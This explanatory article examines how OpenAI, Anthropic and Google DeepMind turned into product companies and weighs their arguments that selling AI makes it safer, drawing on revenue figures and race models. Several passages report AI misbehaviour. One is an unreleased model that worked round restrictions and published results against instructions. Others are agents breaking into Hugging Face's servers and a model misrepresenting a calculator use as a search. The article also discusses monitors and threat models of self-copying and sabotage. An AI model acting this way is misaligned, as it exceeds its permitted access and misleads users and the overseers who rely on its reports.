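# Productization of frontier AI labs: safety claims and commercial deployment

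## How research labs became product companies, and what is disputed

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three began as research groups whose founders said they wanted advanced AI to be safe or beneficial, and now build products for a very large market. Critics say the companies now decide what to build and when to release it based on product revenue, and use the language of safety to justify selling more widely. The companies answer that selling products helps make AI safer. Much of what outsiders know about the risks of these models comes from the companies that sell them, so it matters how far the companies' stated reasons can be trusted.

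### From a nonprofit to the stock market

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, on the theory that a lab with no duty to earn a return could put the public first. Much of its early work had no obvious buyer, and the same was true of DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014. Researchers at both labs spent years teaching neural networks to play video games. Larger models then proved to work better but cost far more than donors were likely to pay, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. It restructured again in 2025.

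Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company legally required to balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives that benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the company's board.

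The labs turned to consumer products late, but did so quickly. OpenAI launched its first, ChatGPT, in November 2022, seven years after the company was founded, as CTV News noted. Google, which had done much of the underlying research, merged DeepMind with its other main AI unit, Google Brain, in April 2023. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

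### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Frontier labs earn money in roughly four ways, of which subscriptions are the most visible. In December 2026, OpenAI counted about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The subscriber figure covers both individual and business plans, so it is not directly comparable with the 50 million consumer subscribers that Search Engine Land reported in February.

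Metered access is the second source of revenue. Developers who build a lab's model into their own software pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Labs also sell the same models to large organizations through enterprise contracts, which Anthropic depends on heavily. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put enterprise customers at roughly 80% of its revenue, with more than 1,000 customers spending at a rate above $1 million a year as of April 2026. The analyst called this income repeatable but not necessarily contractual. A customer who pays by use can move the work to a rival's better model.

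Advertising is the newest and smallest of the four. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said ChatGPT's annualized advertising revenue reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

A lab has to pay for the many specialized chips needed to train a frontier model before it has anything to sell, and it needs more chips to serve the finished model to users. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that OpenAI expects to burn through $45 billion in cash in 2026. According to The Next Web, the company has also committed to spending about $600 billion on computing through 2030, against a revenue target of $280 billion for that year. Fortune (2026) remarked that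 this commitment makes sense only if revenue keeps roughly doubling every year.

Anthropic's position looks different. Its spending commitments are even larger, at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports from the company's accounts that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had positive cash flow for the first half of the year. So Anthropic seems to have needed investors less to cover past losses than to back its spending commitments. Either way, a lab that wants to stay at the frontier needs financial backers who believe in its future sales.

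Anthropic's current revenue figure is more reliable than OpenAI's because the company had to file it with the US securities regulator. Nolan reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI is still private. According to press reports that Forlini summarizes, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before.

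An annualized figure, or run rate, projects the revenue of a short period over twelve months. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure, but Landymore describes a mixture of current subscription income and a projection from recent usage. Quarterly revenue is a fairer basis for comparison with Anthropic. Gizmodo put OpenAI's at $6.7 billion for the quarter to June, and the growth of about 50% that Landymore reports for the following quarter would bring it to about $10 billion. On those numbers, Anthropic, the younger company, whose founders made safety its selling point, now earns considerably more than OpenAI.

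### Productization, and whether "lab" is still the word

Productization is the reorganization of a research lab around products, customers and revenue, so that these shape what the lab builds and when it releases it. Earning money from research is not enough to meet this definition. A university department can license a patent and continue its work as before, and large sales alone do not show that sales influence a lab's decisions.

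The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* that OpenAI and Anthropic had at first built models and paid little attention to products. OpenAI took six months to release an iPhone app for ChatGPT and eight to release one for Android. In their view, both companies had mistaken impressive demonstrations for things people could rely on. By August 2024, they wrote, OpenAI seemed to be changing from a research lab focused on a speculative future into something like a regular product company, and Anthropic had also recognized the need for products. They interpreted the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 as a fight over this shift.

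Narayanan and Kapoor approved of the shift to products, as their title suggests. They listed five problems that a company has to solve before ordinary people will pay for AI: cost, reliability, privacy, safety and security, and the user interface. Safety in this list is one product requirement among several, which is very different from the founders' worry about machines that escape human control. At the time, Anthropic did not train its models on users' data without their explicit permission. Narayanan and Kapoor called this policy admirable but predicted that it would put the company at a disadvantage if it embraced products more fully. Productization can thus make a principle harder to keep even if nobody decides to drop it.

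*Stop calling them labs*, a post by Sawyer on the Effective Altruism Forum, went further and proposed dropping the word "labs". Sawyer argued that laboratories do not sell software to hundreds of millions of people, hire large numbers of lobbyists, or compete for tens of billions in investment, and that the word makes profit-seeking corporations sound like harmless groups of scholars. Sawyer granted that these companies do contain real labs.

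Commenters fairly objected that "AI company" also covers any firm that puts a thin layer of software over someone else's model, so the term doesn't distinguish those firms from the ones that develop the models. They also pointed out that experiments are a large part of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. One commenter thought "lab" might even help to convey danger, since it brings to mind mad scientists and things that escape. Sawyer's best reply was that drug companies also run laboratories full of scientists, but nobody calls them "frontier medicine labs". "Frontier lab" is still in common use, and it is fairly harmless as long as people use it to name a type of company without implying anything about that company's motives.

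### Three claims that often travel together

People who argue about productization tend to accept or reject at least three claims as a group, although different evidence bears on each.

- Revenue drives what the labs do.
- The labs give safety reasons for decisions that commercial reasons produced.
- The labs can reconcile making money with making AI safe.

Evidence that revenue drives labs' behaviour would include release dates that follow a rival's launch, or safety rules that loosen as competition grows. Evidence might also appear in the models themselves. A company that tunes its product for user approval could unintentionally make it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. All of this could happen without dishonesty. OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising was "scaling rapidly" and presented this as good business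 news.

The charge that labs misrepresent their reasons is more serious and harder to prove. "Safety framing" is a neutral term for giving safety as the reason for a decision that also has commercial effects, whether or not safety was the real reason. "Safetywashing," by analogy with greenwashing, is an accusation that a lab is presenting commercial or capability work as safety work. Supporting that accusation takes evidence of what people inside the company thought, or a pattern of decisions that safety concerns don't explain well.

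Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety. If that reading is right, how much a lab talks about safety depends partly on its audience, and investors hear less about it.

Whether the two aims can be reconciled depends more on results than on sincerity. The labs make two main arguments that they can. The first is iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models to the public so that the developer and society learn about risks in small steps. The second is the race to the top, the claim that a commercially successful, careful lab pushes its rivals to adopt better safety practices. Either argument could be right or wrong whatever the executives' motives, so a reader may believe that revenue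 drives the labs and still think the outcome is fine. This was roughly Narayanan and Kapoor's position in 2024.

### Why a single decision rarely reveals the motive

Dots is an OpenAI agent, a program that keeps working on a user's tasks without waiting for a prompt. According to *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网), OpenAI first offered Dots only to Pro subscribers and some business customers, then extended it in December 2026 to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. A cautious company would choose that order because mistakes would surface among fewer people first, but so would a company that wanted to sell its more expensive plans. The rollout is therefore almost no evidence of which kind of company OpenAI is.

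How much a lab's decision should change anyone's opinion of its motives depends on how likely the decision would be if the motive were safety, divided by how likely it would be if the motive were profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety-minded lab and a profit-minded lab would each make a certain release nine times in ten. The ratio is one, so the release should not change an observer's opinion. Now suppose a lab turns down a lucrative customer on safety grounds, which a safety-minded lab would do half the time and a profit-minded lab one time in twenty. The ratio is ten, so the refusal is real evidence that the lab is motivated by safety.

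The informative decisions are those where safety and commercial aims conflict. There are fewer of these than one would hope, partly because caution can be good for business. On the cover of a document meant to sell shares, Anthropic describes its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. A lab that loses one contract by refusing a customer's terms may win several others from customers who want a careful supplier.

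A release may also have no single motive, since a researcher, a sales director and a chief executive can back it for different reasons. People also come to believe what suits them. It is usually more useful to ask whether the company would have decided differently if the opposite choice had brought the commercial gain. Five questions help answer this for any particular release.

1. What safety reason did the company give? It should be specific enough to be wrong. "Defenders need this tool before attackers get it" can be checked later, whereas "society needs time to adapt" fits nearly any release on nearly any date.

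2. What evidence did the company publish with it? Most frontier labs have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and which safeguards they trigger. Test results that outsiders can examine count for more than a statement that the model passed. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a detailed account of a dangerous capability can be dangerous too.

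3. Would a narrower release have served the same aim? A lab can keep a model for internal deployment, meaning use in its own work before or without public release. It can choose a gated release, which gives the model only to selected or verified customers. It can sell access to everyone, or it can publish an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and which it cannot afterwards recall. If the stated aim needed only a gated release and the company sold to everyone, safety does not explain the difference. This is probably the most useful of the five questions, though the answer is often a matter of judgement.

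4. What did the company gain? Revenue is the obvious gain, but a release can also bring in users' data, lift a share price before a funding round or take attention from a competitor. Finding a gain proves little, because nearly every release has one. Its size matters more, and so does its timing. A decision that cost the company money deserves some credit, after allowing for what it may have earned in reputation.

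5. What happened afterwards? The company may have reported what it learned and changed course when something went wrong, or it may have dropped the subject once the product was selling. Harm after a release does not show that the safety reason was insincere, and a quiet year does not show that it was sincere. What the company did with the information is better evidence, particularly if acting on it meant giving up sales.

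## The labs' arguments that selling AI makes it safer

OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued publicly that a company can make AI safer by selling it. Their essays and blog posts contain four separate arguments, numbered below in more formal terms than the companies use. Any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right. For example, a company might learn a great deal from its users and still push its rivals to hurry.

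### Iterative deployment

OpenAI began letting outside developers build on its models in June 2020, and OpenAI later described its approach to such releases as "continuous iteration". In 2023 the company turned this working habit into a theory of how the world should reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. The argument of OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* is roughly this:

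1. Nobody can work out in advance, from theory or laboratory tests alone, how a powerful model will fail or what people will do with it.
2. Real use reveals some of those failures, and it gives people and governments time to adapt.
3. Failures do less damage while models are still weak, so it is better to meet them early.
4. What a company learns from one model carries over to the next.

The labs conclude that a company should release gradually stronger models rather than leave the world only one chance to get things right.

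The safety argument for deployment depends heavily on whether lessons from one model apply to later ones. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 statement of its principles, OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, experience with weak models would teach little, and the sensible policy was to treat them with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expected a continuous series of systems, and wrote that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The same document warns that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

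In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. He cautioned that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ greatly from the old ones.

Sam Altman was still making this argument in November 2026, after his company's AI agents had broken into the systems of several other organizations. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of his remarks at a New York Times conference, he called the break-ins part of a learning process and said that contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe.

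### How much the labs learn from use

Altman's defence conflates two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a company learns something about safety from deployment, and the second is that it learns enough to outweigh the harm a release may do.

Good evidence supports the modest claim. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to forecast how a new model will behave. Researchers take real conversations between users and an earlier model, delete its last reply, and have the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checks the new replies for misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers run the same check on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

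*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. When the true rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly forecast whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI had been preparing for launches with prompts that had caused trouble in the past, but these covered only forbidden content, such as sexual material. For that content, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older prompts, which is close to chance.

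Testing a model on real conversations also makes it harder for the model to tell that it is being tested, and a model that can tell may behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional test material.

The method is far from perfect. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Their employer has an interest in the favourable results, but these are easier to believe because the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes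 and published the failures.

So deployment does teach something. Whether it teaches enough is a question about alternatives, since a company can nearly always release a model more narrowly. Let L be the harm that a company and society later avoid thanks to what a release taught them, and C the harm that the release causes. A wide release makes sense on safety grounds only if

L(wide) − L(narrow) > C(wide) − C(narrow).

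OpenAI's statements mostly give reasons to think that L(wide) is greater than zero, which is a much weaker claim.

The simulation research gives some idea of how much a company can learn from limited use. It used 1.3 million conversations from a period of about eight months, or about one for every 900 of the some 1.2 billion people who now use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI also tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that even a company with no customers can download. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results were still informative.

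One clear advantage of mass use is that it exposes rare failures. If a failure occurs once in every N messages, an investigator has to examine about 3N messages for a 95% chance of seeing it. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Finding a failure that occurs once in ten million would take around 30 million messages, and only a very popular product generates that many. But the company then finds the failure only after it has happened to somebody. That may be acceptable if the failure is a wrong answer about a tax form, but it is much less acceptable if the failure is help with a weapon.

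One episode that OpenAI offered in support of iterative deployment points towards narrow release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had tended to stop when they ran into a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. It once posted its results on a public website despite an instruction to share them only inside the company. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company suspended access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. It then replayed some of these situations, found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and restored limited access.

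This is a convincing example of learning from use, but the users were OpenAI's own staff, and the company learned all of it without selling the model.

The argument that public release helps society adapt is stronger, because schools and courts can't get used to a model that only a lab's employees have seen. But some of this benefit comes from disclosing what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives the example of image generators in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). People can become more suspicious of pictures once they know that a program can produce a realistic picture of any scene, whether or not the program is on sale.

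In a post on its alignment research blog, OpenAI acknowledged that outside evaluators generally can't examine evidence from real use, because the conversations are private. For now, the public mostly has to rely on the labs' own accounts of what they have learned from deployment.

### What a release costs, and what it cannot reveal

A release can speed up competitors by showing them what is possible and what sells. OpenAI recognized this in 2023, when it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might lead it to change its plans for continuous deployment. It did not say how much acceleration would be too much, so outsiders cannot tell whether acceleration has reached that point.

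Some harms are also permanent, and a company can't undo them by withdrawing the model from its service. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that gradual release may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them.

Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, worried instead about the burden of proof. In 2019 the company released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it feared misuse. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed this to outsized caution among people who expected a sudden jump. Brundage, who had taken part in discussions about the release, said that nobody had based the decision on such an expectation. He considered the staged release a good example of iterative deployment, since OpenAI had shared lessons at each step. He feared that the company now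 wanted overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back, and would otherwise "just keep shipping". If he is right, OpenAI now uses iterative deployment, which began as a way to release models cautiously, to justify moving faster.

METR raised a more fundamental objection, that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Safety testing just before launch suits cars and toys, where the main risk is to the buyer, but it comes too late for these dangers. METR still considered pre-release testing necessary, but it also wanted labs to test models before wide internal use, improve their security, monitor what models do inside the company and tell the public more.

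A lab using iterative deployment could therefore release every model in careful steps and still miss the most serious dangers, because customers don't use a model the way the lab's own researchers do. METR's reasoning is equally a problem for critics who assume that a model is safe as long as nobody sells it.

Events in 2026 largely supported METR's view. OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admitted it could have responded earlier to some of the warning signs, and Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The Decoder reported that METR had by then documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and was calling for independent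 investigations of the worst ones.

Internal use is also growing. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August, and that several teams had stopped holding office hours because agents now handle much of the troubleshooting researchers used to come for.

OpenAI reasonably replies that a company can take smaller steps when the risks grow. In its 2025 statement, it mentioned limiting a model to trusted users or restricted environments, or releasing only the tools that an AI has developed. After the trouble with its long-running model, it recommended limited, monitored deployment with the ability to pause or reverse it. These precautions are sensible, but they turn the argument into a case for gated release, so a company that sells a model to everybody needs another reason.

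The modest claim for iterative deployment would be in doubt if forecasts based on real conversations turned out no better than forecasts from laboratory tests. The stronger claim would be in doubt if most serious failures kept turning up in internal use or small trials, so that wide release added little, or if a company kept repeating a kind of failure it said it had learned from. The missed signals before the Hugging Face break-in are some evidence against the stronger claim, because a lesson is useful only if the company acts on it.

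### A seat at the frontier

Anthropic's main justification for building powerful models starts with what its researchers need. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) contains most of the following argument but does not state the need for revenue.

1. Some of the worst safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, and some safety methods work only on those models.
2. Researchers need to train and take apart such models themselves, which a paying customer can't do.
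3. A company that builds them also has more influence on policy and on the rest of the industry.
4. Building them costs far more than donors will give, so the money has to come from investors and customers.

Conclusion: people who care about safety should build frontier models and sell them.

The claim that safety research needs strong models looks more plausible now than in 2023. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways its predecessors had not, so nobody could have studied those failures in the earlier models. In a 2026 statement of its goals, OpenAI wrote that it expects to need AI systems as partners to make enough progress on alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals people intend.

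In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because studying the alignment of the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, offer almost endless material. This supports the view that safety research needs strong models. But if researchers could learn so little from the models of 2023, Anthropic can hardly have needed to be at the frontier that year for research. The company could answer that a lab that had not been building models then would not have the good ones today.

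The argument is too permissive because every product brings in money that can pay for frontier models. A company could use the same reasoning to defend an advertising business or a military contract. The four premises include no criterion for deciding which products are too harmful to sell or how much revenue is enough.

*Core views* describes a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe and Anthropic would want work on it to stop. The company's job would then be to gather the evidence, alert others and help prevent such systems from being built. But Anthropic also warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so a company that sincerely accepted this stopping point could still reach it without noticing.

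Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay shows that the frontier-seat argument is compatible with not selling, at least for a while. It also shows that a lab loses its reason to hold a model back when any rival catches up.

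These arguments assume that other companies will build the technology anyway. Amodei wrote in 2026 that declining to build AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Mowshowitz had already criticized this reasoning in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei. He read Amodei as treating the race as settled and ruling out any serious attempt to change it. The assumption may well be correct, but it is partly self-fulfilling, since each lab that acts on it gives the others more reason to believe it.

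Anthropic's best reply is that people should judge its place at the frontier by how much safety research it produces, whether that research needed the strongest models, and what it argues for when it talks to governments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists policy as one of four priority areas, alongside security, safeguards and alignment, so the company accepts that its influence on policy is part of what justifies its place at the frontier. If it used that influence to weaken rules that would protect the public, it would lose one of its main reasons for being there.

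OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, which gives another useful way to judge the labs' argument. There is no agreed way to measure this ratio, but if a lab's revenue rose many times over while the share of its effort spent on safety shrank, the added revenue would evidently be funding mainly other work.

The argument would also weaken if researchers could do the same work without owning the models. Anthropic has said that ordinary customer access is too limited for this, and it is probably right. But in September 2026 it promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. If they learn as much as Anthropic's own staff, then good safety research requires a frontier lab willing to grant that access, and it matters less whether safety-minded people run the lab. Anthropic could fairly respond that a lab run by other people might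 refuse to grant it.

### The race to the top

Amodei says in his September 2026 essay that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI worse. He hopes that a careful company can use the same competition for good.

1. A company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.
2. Its success shows that caution is affordable, and it makes customers, employees and governments expect caution from everyone else.
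3. Rivals adopt the careful company's practices so as not to look worse.

Conclusion: the industry is safer with a successful, careful lab in it than it would be without one.

Rivals have adopted some safety practices from one another. In March 2023 Anthropic announced that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain levels of capability only if it could meet matching safety standards. It published its safety framework that September, OpenAI published one in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at an international summit in Seoul to produce similar frameworks. OpenAI has said that its own framework helped inspire the promise, though the governments at the summit were also pushing for such frameworks.

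In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, which he called a unilateral commitment. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman spoke in favour of independent auditors and shared standards the same month. In November OpenAI said that it was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that test AI models, according to 凤凰网.

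The episode is only modest evidence for a race to the top. The timing makes OpenAI's step look like imitation, but the company might well have taken it without Anthropic's example. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into other organizations' systems, and the company was under pressure to show that it had independent oversight. It had also written in 2023 that labs should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. The two arrangements may also differ in depth. Anthropic's promise covers training methods and the reporting of incidents, whereas the reports of OpenAI's announcement describe safety evaluations of its models.

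The objection is that rivals also copy speed, probably more readily than they copy safety. A successful launch is visible within days, and a company that ignores it loses customers, whereas outsiders don't see the accidents that a careful company avoids. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* listed "more frequent deployments" among the changes that the company's safety testing had to cope with. OpenAI also said that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025), so following rivals can weaken a lab's safeguards as well as strengthen them.

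Cost also affects which practices spread. Publishing a framework takes some staff time and earns a good deal of goodwill, so one would expect other companies to do it. Delaying a profitable model for three months is much less attractive to imitate, because the first company to do it may simply lose three months of sales.

Defenders can reply that the other labs would have moved fast anyway, and that Anthropic raised the industry's standards a lot while adding little to its speed, since few other companies would have set those standards. That was easier to believe when Anthropic was a small company behind OpenAI. Now that it has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, it does much to set the pace that others try to match.

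Amodei's essay suggests that he no longer thinks imitation is enough. He called on governments to require other frontier companies to accept outside evaluators, as Anthropic had. OpenAI also defends competition on grounds that have little to do with safety. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, it argued that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

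The race-to-the-top argument would look doubtful if rivals adopted only the safety practices that were easy to adopt. It would look worse if the careful lab began relaxing its own rules to keep up, because it would then be following its rivals' standards instead of raising them. The time labs spend testing a finished model before release, and whether that time grows or shrinks as they publish more safety frameworks, is a better measure than the number of frameworks.

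### Safety as a selling point

The simplest of the four arguments is that customers prefer safe models, which would leave the labs little need to choose between profit and caution.

1. Customers want models that follow instructions, tell the truth and behave predictably.
2. Much of the research that produces such models also makes AI safer.
3. Companies invest in what customers will pay for.

Conclusion: the market rewards companies that work on safety.

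Anthropic's *Core views* made a cautious version of this argument. One of its examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Because this made chatbots far more useful, some people in the field questioned whether it had ever been safety research, but Anthropic believed it had. The company also suggested that developers might spend more on safety if they saw that it made their models more valuable.

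OpenAI found a newer example while repairing its long-running model, which tended to lose its instructions during very long tasks. OpenAI reported that training the model to retain them better also kept it aligned for longer. Customers would pay for that improvement, and it makes the model less dangerous to everyone else.

But customers pay mainly to avoid harm to themselves. METR's comparison with cars and toys applies here, because buyers of those products have good reason to care about the tests, whereas a powerful AI model can injure people who never bought it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $10 million a year. If it saves customers $15 million, they will pay for it. If it saves them $1 million and saves other people $100 million, customers will pay at most $1 million, so a company guided only by sales will leave it out, even though including it would make society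 $91 million better off.

Many of the safeguards against the gravest risks are unprofitable in this way. A bank that uses a model to summarize contracts gains almost nothing when the lab protects the model from thieves or stops a stranger from using it to design a pathogen. Some safeguards make the product worse for honest customers. OpenAI deliberately made its new monitor cautious at first, and has since been adjusting it to interrupt legitimate work less often. The company says this has not weakened the protection, but a paying customer would notice the interruptions long before noticing any loss of safety.

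Research that looks for hidden faults is in a similar position. Anthropic distinguishes between methods for making models behave well and the study of whether they do. Customers benefit directly from the methods. A study that finds a model behaving well only because it recognizes the test produces nothing the company can sell, at least until someone fixes the problem.

The labs could answer that the interests of customers and strangers are converging as models become agents. A company whose AI agent breaks into another firm's computers may face a lawsuit and bad publicity, so it has reason to pay for an agent that won't. This probably makes the argument stronger than it was when chatbots only produced text. But much of the incentive comes from the risk that a court will make the customer pay, which would be an argument for clear liability rules as much as for trusting the market. This incentive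 also does little to prevent disasters too large for any company to compensate.

Anthropic's success with businesses fits the idea that safety helps sell AI, but those businesses may have just found its models more useful. A lab's choices when it has to save money would be stronger evidence. If it kept the safeguards that protect its customers and cut the ones that protect only other people, the market would be rewarding reliability, and other safety work would still need another source of funding.

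## What models of competition predict about safety

Whether a careful lab makes the industry safer depends on how its rivals respond. Researchers have studied this with game theory, working out what each competitor would do if it expected the others to pursue their own interests too. These models can help determine whether, and under what conditions, companies that sincerely want to avoid a disaster would still cut corners on safety, but they can't reveal what OpenAI or Anthropic wants.

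### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. It has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. Chance sets it between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- µ is the highest possible capability. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When µ is small, the teams are so evenly matched that cutting corners decides it.
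- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, so every team wants to avoid one.

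Suppose the teams choose s without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

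s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if µ is at least en.

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams start at a safer level of 0.6, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.006 from its better chance of winning and loses only 0.005 through the added risk. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. The table shows what happens as capability matters less and when the teams know more.

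| µ | Safety level if teams know nothing | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | Disaster risk if each knows its own capability | Disaster risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge increases the danger because a team can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams, so a narrow lead leaves little room for caution. The harm from full disclosure depends on enmity, though. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is zero if teams know nothing, 56% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if everything is public.

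Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With µ = 1, e = 1 and no information, five teams choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

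### When safer technology leads to more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about rivalry between states, shows how better safety research can backfire. In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each step, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

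In one example, one state starts ahead and enmity is fairly low. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states hold back, and they use a weaker version if they draw level. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy the powerful version immediately. An advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, though a much larger cut would lower it.

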